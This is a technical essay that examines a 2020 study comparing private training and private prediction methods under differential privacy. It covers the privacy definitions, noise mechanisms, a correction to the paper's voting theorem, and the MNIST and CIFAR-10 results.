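# Van der Maaten and Hannun on the Trade-Offs of Private Prediction

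## What private prediction guarantees

*The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (2020), by Laurens van der Maaten and Awni Hannun, then at Facebook AI Research, compares two ways for an organisation to protect its training data when outsiders see only a model's predictions. The organisation can train the model as usual and randomise each prediction, or it can build privacy into training so that the model itself reveals little about the data. In the paper's experiments, private training usually gave more accurate predictions for the same level of privacy. Van der Maaten and Hannun called this perhaps surprising. It is surprising because randomising a few predictions seems much easier than making a whole model private.

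### How predictions leak

Van der Maaten and Hannun give the example of a hotel recommendation service. The operator trains a model on all customers' reservations, which it keeps private, and shows each customer recommendations. Because the recommendations depend on the model's parameters, which depend on the reservations, someone who collects enough recommendations may be able to infer other people's bookings. Suppose only one guest has booked both a certain mountain lodge and a hotel beside a cancer clinic. If the service starts recommending the clinic hotel to people who like the lodge, an observer who knows the lodge's regulars has evidence that one of them booked the clinic hotel.

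Keeping a model's parameters on a server does not prevent attackers from learning about its training data. Van der Maaten and Hannun cite several attacks that reconstruct a model's parameters from a series of its predictions. A less ambitious attack, membership inference, determines whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) cites a successful membership inference attack on Amazon's and Google's prediction services that used only their public interfaces. If the training data came from patients with one disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. An attacker with an incomplete record can also try each possible value of the missing field and see which version appears to have been in the training data.

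### The definition

Differential privacy limits all such attacks at once, by limiting how much any single training example can affect what outsiders see. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one example. Let outsiders send B queries, where B is the inference budget, the number of predictions that the guarantee covers. For any B queries, and for any sets of possible answers Y₁ to Y_B, van der Maaten and Hannun require that

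Pr[every prediction b falls in Y_b, training on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[every prediction b falls in Y_b, training on D′] + δ

The privacy loss ε bounds the factor by which one training example can change the probabilities of the predictions. The privacy failure probability δ allows a small additional change, and δ = 0 allows none. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′, the datasets that differ in that example, are interchangeable.

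At ε = 1 the factor is e, about 2.72. With δ = 0, a set of answers that would come up 10% of the time without a given reservation in the data comes up between 3.7% and 27% of the time when that reservation is included. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) restates the bound as a limit on how sure an attacker can become that a record was in the training set. Whatever the attack, an attacker who starts out 50% sure can end up at most 73% sure, and one who starts at 1% stays below 3%. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, expresses the guarantee statistically, as a limit on the error rates of any membership test. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members can catch at most 14% of members.

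The protection weakens fast as ε grows. At ε = 10, the attacker who began at 50% confidence may reach 99.995%. Practitioners still use such values. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, classes ε ≤ 1 as strong protection and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable, and notes that values in the strong range often greatly reduce the accuracy of large models. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) keeps the same tiers for synthetic data and calls the guarantee alone vacuous above 10. Cyffers argues that intuition from small cases overstates the danger of a large ε. In a yes-or-no survey where people give their true answer 75% of the time, ε is 1.1. If they choose among 3,790 emoji and still give the true one 75% of the time, ε is 9.3. This is a fair point about surveys with thousands of possible answers, but membership inference has only two, and there a formal guarantee of ε = 10 rules out almost nothing.

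The definition above covers one training example, but a frequent traveller may have twenty reservations in the hotel's data. Dwork and Feldman state the general rule, called group privacy, that when δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one example implies a guarantee of kε for k examples. An operator who guarantees ε = 1 per reservation therefore guarantees this traveller only ε = 20.

δ should be tiny. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, treats it as the probability of events one is willing to ignore and suggests 10⁻⁶ or less. Stemmer (2024), in *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction*, explains that an algorithm can satisfy the definition and still publish about δn of its n records outright, on average, so δn should be far below 1. Van der Maaten and Hannun mostly use δ = 0 or δ = 10⁻⁵. On the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard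 set of handwritten digits, the second choice makes δn equal to 0.6, which is not far below 1. This matters less than it might seem, because their methods fail by letting the privacy loss occasionally rise slightly above ε, not by publishing records.

### Paying once or paying per prediction

The post-processing property favours private training. Further computation on a private output cannot make it less private, so long as the computation does not use the data again. A privately trained model answers a query using only its parameters and the query, so one guarantee on the parameters covers every prediction. In the notation above, B is infinite, and the owner could also publish the parameters.

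A private prediction method loses more privacy with each new answer, because each answer draws on an ordinary model that contains information about its training data. Composition rules determine how these losses add up. When δ = 0, the total is the sum of the individual losses. The probabilities of independent answers multiply, so the factors e^ε multiply too, and B answers with a privacy loss of ε each have a total privacy loss of Bε.

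Steinke shows that no general rule can beat this sum when δ = 0. His worst case is a release of B noisy numbers, all of which one person's record pushes in the same direction. The total loss reaches its maximum only if the noise on every one of them comes out positive, which has probability 2⁻ᴮ, about one in a million for twenty numbers. A δ above 0 permits the owner to ignore coincidences of that kind, and the bound then improves a good deal. The improved rule goes by the name of advanced composition. In the form that Yan (2026), in *Private Prediction via Shrinkage*, gives, B answers with loss ε each have a total loss of

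ε′ = √(2B ln(1/δ′)) · ε + Bε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

where δ′ is the failure probability that the rule adds. For small ε the first term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square root of B. Working backwards from a total of ε = 1 gives the loss that each prediction may incur:

| Inference budget B | Loss per prediction, δ = 0 | Loss per prediction, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.065 |
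| 100 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00020 |

The owner may use whichever bound is better, which is plain addition up to about 24 predictions and the square-root bound beyond that, with an advantage that keeps growing. Even so, with a budget of a million predictions, one reservation may shift the probability of any single answer by no more than about one part in 5,000. A smaller allowed shift requires more randomness, which causes more wrong answers. When the budget runs out, the owner must stop giving new answers or give up the guarantee.

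### The theoretical case for private prediction

Researchers developed private prediction methods because training a private model can require a great deal of data, and often nobody needs the model itself. Dwork and Feldman observed that companies usually expose only an interface to the models they train on user data, that credit bureaus do the same, and that an interface would be enough for most medical diagnostics. They defined a prediction interface as private if the whole exchange of queries and answers is differentially private with respect to the training data, even when an attacker picks each query after seeing the previous answers. They then focused on the most basic case, studying how much data a single private prediction requires.

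A single private prediction turned out to need little extra data. For a class of yes-or-no rules, the amount of data a learner needs depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way. If some rule in the class fits the data perfectly and the learner may err on a fraction α of new cases, ordinary training needs on the order of d/α examples. Dwork and Feldman showed that one private prediction needs about d/(εα), up to logarithmic factors, using a randomised vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. They also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. At ε = 1, a single private prediction therefore needs about as much data as a non-private one. The general bound for private training with δ = 0 replaces d with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class, and for many classes private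 training does need more data than private prediction.

Threshold functions are the standard example. Suppose a laboratory wants to flag every blood reading at or above some cut-off, and must learn the cut-off from labelled readings on a scale with N possible values. The VC dimension is 1, so without privacy a fixed number of examples is enough, however fine the scale. Private training with δ = 0 needs a number of examples that grows with log N. With δ above 0, the number grows far more slowly but still without limit. Naor, Nissim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Private Everlasting Prediction* that on an infinite scale, such as the real numbers, no amount of data is enough for private training.

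For a single prediction, the number of examples needed does not depend on the size of the scale. Dwork and Feldman gave an algorithm that sorts the examples and goes through those below the queried reading from lowest to highest. The probability of answering "flag" starts at 1/2. Each example labelled "flag" raises it by a factor of roughly e^ε, and each example with the other label lowers it by the same factor, but the algorithm keeps the probability between α and 1 − α. One example can therefore change the probability of either answer only slightly. If a perfect cut-off exists, their bound gives an expected error of at most 10% at ε = 1 from about 1,300 examples, whether the scale has a thousand values or infinitely many.

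The contrast is milder in a real database than in theory. When δ is above 0, the slow growth follows the iterated logarithm, the number of times one must take logarithms to bring N down to 1, which is at most 5 for any scale a computer could store. When δ = 0, the gap is more serious because log N is 64 for 64-bit readings.

Real labels contain errors, and often no rule fits them perfectly. The learner can then aim only to come within α of the best rule in the class, which theorists call agnostic learning. Dwork and Feldman could guarantee this for one private prediction with about d/(εα³) examples, but the lower bound was d/α² + d/(εα), and they left the gap open. *Private Realizable-to-Agnostic Transformation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Li, Wang and Ye, 2025) closed it up to logarithmic factors. Learning from noisy labels takes about d/α² examples even without privacy. At ε =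 1 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants, the privacy term is a tenth of that, while the older guarantee was ten times that. This supports the 2018 intuition that one private prediction needs few more examples than a non-private one.

### From one query to many

A hotel site answers many queries. Yan explains that applying composition to the single-query result multiplies the training data needed for B predictions by about √B, so a million predictions take a thousand times the data of one. The number of predictions therefore grows at most quadratically with the size of the training set, which Stemmer calls an obstacle to the acceptance of private prediction. With 50,000 examples and a class of VC dimension 1,000, the formula allows roughly 2,500 predictions, ignoring constants, and a busy service would use those up in minutes.

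Naor and colleagues proved that if an interface answers an unlimited number of queries from its original training set alone, then a private training algorithm exists that needs no more data. The interface can therefore need less data than private training only if it also learns from something else, such as the queries. For long but finite streams of queries that are fixed in advance and arrive one at a time, Yan replaces the √B in the earlier bound with a power of log B, but the new bound grows much faster with the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 10, and again ignoring constants, it improves on the old bound only beyond around 10¹⁶ queries.

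Because bounds like these describe worst cases and leave out constants, a practitioner cannot use them to determine which method works best on a given dataset with an inference budget of 100 or 10,000. Earlier experiments had tested private training, but not in the setting where outsiders see only predictions. Van der Maaten and Hannun tested three private training methods and two private prediction methods in this setting to give practitioners some guidance on which to use. They measured how accuracy changes with the privacy loss ε, the privacy failure probability δ, the inference budget B and the number of training examples. Meta AI's *Private prediction methods* (2020), the company's announcement of 22 July, adds that Facebook runs machine-learning models across its products and wanted to understand their privacy implications.

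The paper appears to have remained a preprint. Laurens van der Maaten's dblp bibliography page, last updated in May 2024, lists it only in that form, although the page does include a later conference version of another 2020 preprint by the same two researchers and a colleague. The code, which Facebook released with the paper, covers all five methods and reproduces the experiments.

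## How the five methods add noise

The five methods add randomness at different points. Three are private training methods. Model sensitivity adds noise to the finished parameters, loss perturbation adds it to the function that training minimises, and differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) adds it to every training update. The other two are private prediction methods. Prediction sensitivity adds noise to a model's scores, and subsample-and-aggregate takes a randomised vote among many models.

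| Method | Where the noise enters | Needs a linear model and convex loss | Allows δ = 0 | Noise grows with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sensitivity | Trained parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss perturbation | Training loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| DP-SGD | Every training update | No | No | No |
| Prediction sensitivity | Scores for each query | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsample-and-aggregate | Vote on each query | No | Yes | Yes |

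### How far one example can move a model

Both sensitivity methods rely on one bound. Van der Maaten and Hannun start from a standard training objective:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θᵀxₙ, yₙ) + λR(θ)

Here N is the number of training examples, and the loss ℓ measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts the label yₙ from the input xₙ. The regulariser R penalises large parameters, and the owner chooses its strength λ. The model is linear, so θ is a table with a row for each of D input features and a column for each of C classes. Multiplying θ by an input gives one score per class, called a logit. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, so the model has 7,840 parameters.

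Now replace one training example. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is never longer than K, and no input is longer than 1, then the old example contributed at most K/N to the slope of J and the new one contributes at most K/N. The slope at any point therefore changes by at most 2K/N. At the old minimum the slope was zero, so it is now at most 2K/N. The loss is convex and the regulariser is strongly convex, which means that the slope of J grows by at least λ for every unit of distance. The new minimum must then lie close to the old one:

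‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ 2K/(Nλ)

For the logistic loss used in the experiments, K is √2, because the gradient is the difference between two probability vectors, which are at most √2 apart. With MNIST's 60,000 images and λ = 0.01, one image can move the parameters by at most 0.0047. A larger λ makes this bound smaller, but it also pulls the parameters towards zero regardless of the data, so the model fits less well.

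Deep networks have no comparable bound. Their loss is not convex in the parameters and can have many minima, so changing one training example may lead training to a different minimum. Van der Maaten and Hannun could therefore use only DP-SGD and subsample-and-aggregate on deep networks.

### Noise on the parameters

For model sensitivity, the owner minimises J as usual and then adds to θ a random matrix Z with density proportional to e^(−β‖Z‖), where β = Nλε/(2K). Replacing one training example shifts θ by at most 2K/(Nλ), so the density of θ + Z at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This completes the privacy proof, which does not involve B.

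The difficulty is that noise of this shape grows with the number of parameters. Its average length is DC/β, which at ε = 1 is 7,840 times the distance it has to hide. In the example with λ = 0.01, the average length is about 37.

A small δ greatly reduces the noise because it permits Gaussian noise. The ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails, so no fixed factor e^ε bounds it everywhere, and δ has to cover the tails. The standard deviation is 2Kα/(Nλ√(2ε)), where a short numerical search finds α from ε and δ. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is 3.7 times the sensitivity for each parameter. The whole noise matrix is then about 330 times as long as the sensitivity, a reduction by a factor of 24.

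### Noise in the loss

Loss perturbation randomises the problem before training starts. The owner draws a noise matrix Z once and then minimises

(1/N) [ Σ ℓ(θᵀxₙ, yₙ) + λR(θ) + tr(Zᵀθ) + (ρ/2)‖θ‖² ]

The term tr(Zᵀθ) multiplies each parameter by its own random number and adds up the products, which tilts the loss in a random direction. The last term is extra regularisation. Z has the same kind of density as before, now with β = ε/(2K), and ρ must be at least 2LC/ε, where L bounds the curvature of the loss and equals 1/2 for the logistic loss. With ten classes and ε = 1, ρ is at least 10. (The main text of the paper prints the last term without the factor 1/N. The proof in the appendix includes it.)

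To prove privacy, van der Maaten and Hannun work out which noise matrix Z would have produced a given θ. For given data, exactly one Z fits, because the slope is zero at the minimum. Adding one example changes that Z by at most K, which changes the probability density of Z by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The extra example also changes how densely the possible values of θ lie around that point. This contributes a second factor, and ρ is large enough to keep it below e^(ε/2). The proof requires a linear model and a convex loss, but the loss need not be strictly convex.

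Model sensitivity has to add enough noise for the flattest objective that the assumptions allow, with a curvature of only λ. Loss perturbation can do better on real data because the loss curves steeply where many examples constrain a parameter, so the same random perturbation moves the minimum less. Gaussian noise helps here too. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it is about 18 times smaller per parameter on MNIST than the noise for δ = 0.

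The proof for loss perturbation covers adding or removing an example, whereas the sensitivity bound above covers replacing one, which is a bigger change. If one example replaces another, the matching Z can move by 2K, and the same steps with δ = 0 give a privacy loss of 1.5ε. Loss perturbation therefore needs less noise than the sensitivity methods at the same stated ε partly because its ε gives a slightly weaker guarantee.

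### Noise in every update

DP-SGD needs neither convexity nor linearity, because it imposes a limit on each example's influence instead of deriving one. At each update, the training program draws a random batch of m examples and computes a separate gradient gₙ for each. It shortens any gradient longer than a clip value ν to exactly ν, adds up the results, and adds Gaussian noise before averaging:

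g̃ = (1/m) [ Σ gₙ / max(1, ‖gₙ‖/ν) + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σν ]

One example contributes at most ν to the sum, whatever the example or the model. The owner has to tune ν, because a low value discards information from examples with large gradients and a high value increases the noise.

Setting σ to √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε makes a single update (ε, δ)-private for the examples in its batch. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is 4.8. Batches are sampled at random, so most updates do not use a given example, and this adds protection. Van der Maaten and Hannun cite a theorem that this sampling multiplies both ε and δ by m/N, the fraction of the data sampled. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training, a batch of 600 is 1.2% of the data.

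Training takes many updates, and their privacy losses add up. A hundred passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 600 take more than 8,000 updates. Van der Maaten and Hannun find the σ that keeps the total loss within a chosen ε and δ by using a moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy loss over all updates and gives a tighter bound than general composition rules. The amount of noise DP-SGD needs therefore depends on the length of training. Because the noise is Gaussian, DP-SGD cannot achieve δ = 0.

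### Noise on the scores

In prediction sensitivity, the owner keeps an ordinary linear model and adds fresh noise to the C logits for every query. Every input has norm at most 1, so replacing a training example changes the logits by no more than it changes the parameters, and the bound is again 2K/(Nλ). The noise density has the same form as for model sensitivity, with β = Nλε/(2KB). B is in the denominator because the privacy losses of the B answers add up. The method makes the same assumptions as model sensitivity.

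Because the two methods share a bound, their formulas can be compared directly. The comparison here is of the noise that reaches each logit, assuming δ = 0, the same λ and a query of length 1. Parameter noise has DC dimensions, and its standard deviation per parameter is about √(DC) times 2K/(Nλε). A logit combines D noisy parameters, but it receives only as much noise as one parameter has, because the squared weights in the query sum to 1. Logit noise has C dimensions and must cover B answers, so its standard deviation is about B√C times 2K/(Nλε). The ratio of logit noise to parameter noise is B/√D.

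With D = 784, the break-even point is near B = 28. At B = 100 the logit noise is 3.6 times as large as the noise from perturbed parameters, and at B = 10,000 it is 357 times as large. These figures come from the formulas, but in practice each method may do best at a different λ. Parameter noise also carries a risk that the averages don't show, because the owner draws it only once and a bad draw affects every answer.

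With Gaussian noise, prediction sensitivity has no advantage over adding noise to the parameters, because the standard deviation depends on the sensitivity and no longer on the number of dimensions. For a single query of length 1, the two methods add identical noise to the logits, but the noisy parameters can be reused for unlimited queries. At B = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's procedure for prediction sensitivity adds roughly 50 times as much noise. Meta AI advised adding noise to the parameters rather than the predictions in most practical scenarios, and for these two methods the formulas alone support that advice.

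### A randomised vote

Subsample-and-aggregate trains T classifiers on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions using the randomised vote that Dwork and Feldman used for single predictions. For each query, every classifier votes for a class, and the service returns class y with probability proportional to e^(β × votes for y). Each training example affects only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote per query. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on anything else about the models, so they can be deep networks or decision trees.

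The parameter β controls how closely the answer follows the vote. At β = 0 the service picks a class at random, and at a large β it nearly always returns the winner. Van der Maaten and Hannun set β = ε/B when δ = 0. When δ is above 0 they use the larger of ε/B and

β = √(2/B) · (√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)))

which shrinks only with the square root of B.

Even a perfect set of models gives wrong answers under this rule. Suppose that all 256 models, the number in most of the paper's experiments, vote for the right one of ten classes. The service then returns the right label with probability e^(256β)/(e^(256β) + 9). At ε = 1 this gives:

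| Inference budget B | Right label, δ = 0 | Right label, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 59% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 16% |

Disagreement among the models further lowers the chance of returning the right label. At B = 100 and δ = 0, if 200 models vote for the right class and the other 56 all vote for the same wrong class, the method returns the right label only 43% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

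More models would help, since the exponent is β times the number of votes. Under the paper's formula, a unanimous vote needs 514 models to reach 95% at B = 100 and δ = 0. But each model would then train on only about 117 MNIST images, compared with 234 when there are 256 models, and weaker models disagree more. Dwork and Feldman's analysis involves the same trade-off. For yes-or-no questions that some rule answers perfectly, they prove that 6 ln(4/α)/ε models are enough for one private prediction with error α. At α = 0.1, that is 23 models for one prediction with ε = 1, but 2,214 for 100 predictions with ε = 0.01 each.

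### A missing factor of two

Van der Maaten and Hannun claim in Theorem 7 that β = ε/B gives a privacy loss of ε. This value of β is too large, because the loss approaches 2ε in the worst case.

The probability of a class is e^(β × votes) for that class divided by the sum of these terms over all classes. When a model switches its vote, the numerator can change by a factor of e^β, and the denominator can change by almost as much in the opposite direction. The published proof compares only the numerators. With two classes, 256 models and β = 0.01, changing the vote from 1 against 255 to 0 against 256 lowers the probability of the losing class from 7.31% to 7.18%. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.0185, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.01. With ten classes, the same switch gives a logarithm of 0.0154.

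The exponential mechanism is a standard technique that chooses an option with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. The mechanism's usual definition includes the missing factor. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, explain that the factor accounts for changes in the normalising sum. It is unnecessary when a change in the data can push the scores in only one direction, but it is necessary here because a switched vote raises one count and lowers another. It is still necessary when the change is adding or removing an example, since the affected model still casts a vote.

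The mistake may come from Dwork and Feldman. Like van der Maaten and Hannun, they use e^(ε × votes) in their informal description of the vote, but the algorithm in their formal proof correctly halves the exponent. The pseudocode in the 2020 paper uses the larger exponent, so anyone who reuses Facebook's code should check which one it applies.

When δ = 0, setting β = ε/(2B) fixes the error. The corrected vote with a budget of B then performs like the published one with a budget of 2B. For 256 unanimous models at B = 100, the chance of choosing the right label drops from 59% to 29%. The error makes a private prediction method look more accurate than it is, so correcting it strengthens the paper's main conclusion.

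The square-root formula for δ above 0 holds, but its proof contains two mistakes. It relies on Theorem 7, and it replaces e^β − 1 with the smaller number β where an upper bound is needed. The second mistake amounts to about 0.02% of the total privacy loss at B = 100 and ε = 1. The proof for Gaussian prediction sensitivity also contains the second mistake, with an equally small effect.

The formula holds because the vote has a property called bounded range, which David Durfee and Ryan Rogers introduced in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019). The property concerns the logarithm of the ratio between each possible answer's probabilities under two neighbouring datasets. In an arbitrary mechanism with privacy loss 2β, these values can lie anywhere from −2β to 2β, a span of 4β. In the vote, they all fall within a span of 2β, though its position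 varies with the data. The typical loss over many answers depends on the width of the span, so the vote accumulates much less loss than its worst single answer suggests.

Cesar and Rogers (2020), in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating*, put numbers on this. They use concentrated differential privacy, a variant of the definition in which each mechanism has a cost and the costs simply add up. A mechanism with span α costs at most α²/8. With α = 2β, each vote costs β²/2, and B votes cost Bβ²/2. Converting back to ordinary differential privacy gives a total loss of

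Bβ²/2 + β√(2B ln(1/δ))

Van der Maaten and Hannun set this expression equal to ε to obtain their β, so their formula gives the guarantee they state. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a shorter proof of the α²/8 bound. Harrison and Manurangsi, in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derive the exact worst-case value, which approaches α²/8 as α becomes small, so the bound leaves little room for improvement.

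The problem remains for small budgets. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's rule picks ε/B for every budget up to 24, because ε/B is larger than the value from the square-root formula. At B = 10, Cesar and Rogers's results then guarantee only that the privacy loss is at most 1.57, which exceeds the target of 1. The owner can avoid this by using the square-root formula at small budgets too, which lowers β from 0.1 to 0.065. This change hardly matters when 256 models agree, but with 16 models, the number in the paper's deep-network experiments, it lowers the chance that a unanimous vote returns the right label from 35% to 24%.

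## What the experiments found

Van der Maaten and Hannun tested all five methods on MNIST with linear models. On CIFAR-10 they used a deep network, so they could test only DP-SGD and subsample-and-aggregate. They scored each method by the share of test images it labelled correctly. This measure suits subsample-and-aggregate, whose vote returns only a label, but it ignores the scores that the other methods can also return.

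Because every method is random, Van der Maaten and Hannun repeated each experiment 100 times on one fixed split into training and test images, and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviations reflect the methods' randomness, but not how much the results would change with different training images.

On MNIST, subsample-and-aggregate used 256 models, each trained on 234 images. Van der Maaten and Hannun used cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength λ, from values between 0.00001 and 0.5, and DP-SGD's clip value. DP-SGD and the voting models had no explicit regulariser, because gradient noise and averaging over many models have an effect similar to regularisation.

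### Privacy loss and inference budget

With δ = 0 and a budget of 100 predictions, subsample-and-aggregate was the most accurate method at most values of ε, but loss perturbation was best at small values. Model sensitivity was less accurate than both, and prediction sensitivity did poorly throughout.

The voting formula explains why small values of ε make the vote so much less accurate. At B = 100, when all 256 models agree on the right digit, the vote returns it 95% of the time at ε = 2, 59% at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 0.5.

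In a second comparison, Van der Maaten and Hannun fixed ε at 1 and varied the budget B. The vote was more accurate at small budgets, but loss perturbation overtook it at about 80 predictions because the accuracy of a privately trained model does not depend on B. Loss perturbation was thus ahead at ε = 1 and B = 100, so the vote's lead in the first comparison occurred only at values of ε above 1, which *How to DP-fy ML* does not class as strong protection.

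The crossover also implies that loss perturbation's accuracy at ε = 1 and δ = 0 was at most about 73%. Loss perturbation was about level with the vote at a budget of B = 80, where even a unanimous vote returns the right digit only 73% of the time.

Allowing δ = 10⁻⁵ changed the ranking. DP-SGD, which requires δ > 0, became the most accurate method in the comparison at B = 100, which covered ε only up to 1. At ε = 1, both DP-SGD and loss perturbation did at least as well as the vote at every budget.

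Even at a small budget of B = 10, where the noise rarely overturns a clear majority among 256 models, private training did at least as well as the vote. This result is the most informative because noise can't explain it. A likely reason is that each voting model learned from 234 images, while a privately trained model learned from all 60,000. A tighter privacy analysis would reduce the noise in the vote, but it would not give the voting models more data.

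Van der Maaten and Hannun also varied δ, at ε = 1 and B = 100. Loss perturbation, model sensitivity and DP-SGD worked well even when δ was very small. In loss perturbation, lowering δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ increases the Gaussian noise by only 38%. The vote gained the most from a larger δ. Its maximum accuracy, reached when the vote is unanimous, rises from 59% at δ = 0 to 82% at a δ of only 10⁻¹⁰. Prediction sensitivity needed δ values that Van der Maaten and Hannun considered unacceptably high.

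### Training data, dimensions and classes

The remaining MNIST experiments used δ = 0 and B = 100, which excluded DP-SGD. To vary the size of the training set, Van der Maaten and Hannun generated up to one million digit images with the program InfiMNIST. At ε = 1, the vote did comparatively well with few examples, which they attributed to the regularising effect of averaging. Loss perturbation and model sensitivity did well with many examples, because they need less noise as the training set grows.

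This comparison put the vote at a disadvantage on large training sets, because the number of models stayed at 256. With 256 models, the ceiling is 59% regardless of the number of digits. An owner with a million digits could train 1,024 models on 977 digits each, more than four times as many per model as in the main MNIST experiments. The ceiling would then exceed 99.9%. *How to DP-fy ML* cites the study as evidence that private training gives better accuracy when the budget is large or training data are plentiful. The evidence about plentiful data is weaker than it looks, because an owner with that much data would train more than 256 models.

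Van der Maaten and Hannun varied the number of input dimensions by compressing the images with principal component analysis, which replaces the pixels with a smaller set of combined features. Loss perturbation and model sensitivity were more competitive with fewer dimensions, because a smaller model needs less parameter noise. For model sensitivity, reducing the dimensions from 784 to 50 cuts the noise in each score to about a quarter, if λ stays the same. An owner who computes the components from private data must also account for what the components reveal about that data.

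Van der Maaten and Hannun varied the number of classes by keeping only the first few digits. Accuracy fell for every method as they added classes, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. They attributed the fall to the harder classification problem, but the privacy noise must also contribute. At ε = 1, a unanimous vote is right 93% of the time with two classes, far more often than with ten.

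Both tuning parameters, λ and the number of models T, worked best at intermediate values. In loss perturbation, a small λ let the model fit the random perturbation, and a large λ kept it from fitting the data. The best λ depended on ε. For the vote, more models raised accuracy until each had too few images to learn from. The computation needed for training and answering queries also grows in proportion to T.

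Van der Maaten and Hannun summarised the effects of increasing each variable as follows:

| Variable increased | Privacy loss ε | Failure probability δ | Accuracy | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples N | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Classes C | Rises | No change | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Input dimensions D | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises | Rises |
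| Inference budget B | Rises | Rises | Falls | No change | No change |
| Number of models T | Falls | No change | Rises, then falls | Rises | Rises |
| Regularisation λ | Falls | Falls | Rises, then falls | No change | No change |

The table is a simplification. B affects only the private prediction methods, and T affects only the vote. T doesn't appear in the vote's privacy formula, so adding models lowers ε only if the owner also lowers β. Having more models lets the owner do this with less loss of accuracy. More input dimensions give a model more information, but they also increase the noise in model sensitivity and loss perturbation, so those methods may not become more accurate.

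### Deep networks on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Van der Maaten and Hannun trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network. They replaced its batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch, with group normalisation, which handles each image separately. DP-SGD needs this change because it clips a separate gradient for each image. Trained without privacy, the modified network reached 86.6% accuracy.

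The vote used 16 networks, each trained on 3,125 images. With 256 networks, each would have had only 195. The voting networks trained for 500 passes through their data, but DP-SGD, which loses privacy with every pass, ran for only 100.

All the CIFAR-10 results used δ = 10⁻⁵. The vote outperformed DP-SGD in some cases where the prediction budget was small and ε was large, but DP-SGD did better in most others. At ε = 1, DP-SGD began to outperform the vote at about five predictions.

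The small number of networks helps explain why this happened so early. Under the published rule, 16 unanimous networks return the right label 99.7% of the time at B = 2, 73% at B = 5, 35% at B = 10 and 13% at B = 100. Real networks disagree, so actual accuracy was lower.

Neither method came close to the ordinary network's accuracy. Even at ε = 5, the best private model was at least 30% less accurate, so its accuracy was at most 57% if the gap is in percentage points, or 61% if it is relative. Noise in the vote cannot explain a gap of that size, because at the ε = 5 and B = 10 used in that comparison, the noisy vote returns the networks' unanimous choice 99.7% of the time. The networks themselves must have been much weaker than one trained on all 50,000 images. Van der Maaten and Hannun varied T only on MNIST, so they left open whether 16 was a good choice.

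### The effect of correcting the vote

Halving β repairs Theorem 7, but the vote then performs at any given number of predictions as the published version did at twice that number. The MNIST crossover at δ = 0 therefore moves from about 80 predictions to about 40.

The correction also affects the first MNIST comparison, at B = 100. The corrected vote needs twice the ε to reach the same accuracy, and loss perturbation improves as ε rises, so the vote now starts to lead at an ε above 2. On CIFAR-10, halving β moves the crossover from about five predictions to two or three.

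Loss perturbation would have to run at ε = 0.67 to guarantee ε = 1 against replacing an example as well as adding or removing one. This would make it less accurate and move the crossover somewhat past 40.

At both crossovers, the product εT was about three times the budget before the correction (256 against 80, and 16 against 5) and about six times the budget after it. As a rough guide for ten-class problems, a vote is therefore unlikely to win once the budget exceeds a sixth of εT. Two crossovers are weak evidence for a rule, however, and on MNIST with δ = 10⁻⁵ the vote had no lead at any budget.

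### How far the results reach

The experiments used two small image datasets with ten classes each. That is a narrow basis for Meta AI's description of the study as a test in realistic machine-learning scenarios, and neither dataset resembles hotel reservations or medical records. Van der Maaten and Hannun also tested only one voting rule, with a simple way of adding up privacy losses.

A later experiment addresses several of these limits. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, tested a differentially private vote on six datasets: two tabular, two image and two text. They added Gaussian noise to the vote counts and used a composition rule that is exact for such noise. They also used the best number of models in each case, without counting any privacy loss from choosing it. They aimed for the protection against membership inference that ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵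 provide.

Accuracy still fell to chance as the number of queries grew, and it remained tolerable only at lower query volumes on the simpler tasks. This is good evidence that the vote's weakness at large budgets does not come from MNIST, a poor choice of T or loose composition. These results do not show where private training overtakes the vote on those datasets, because Zhu and colleagues took their private training figures from published work.

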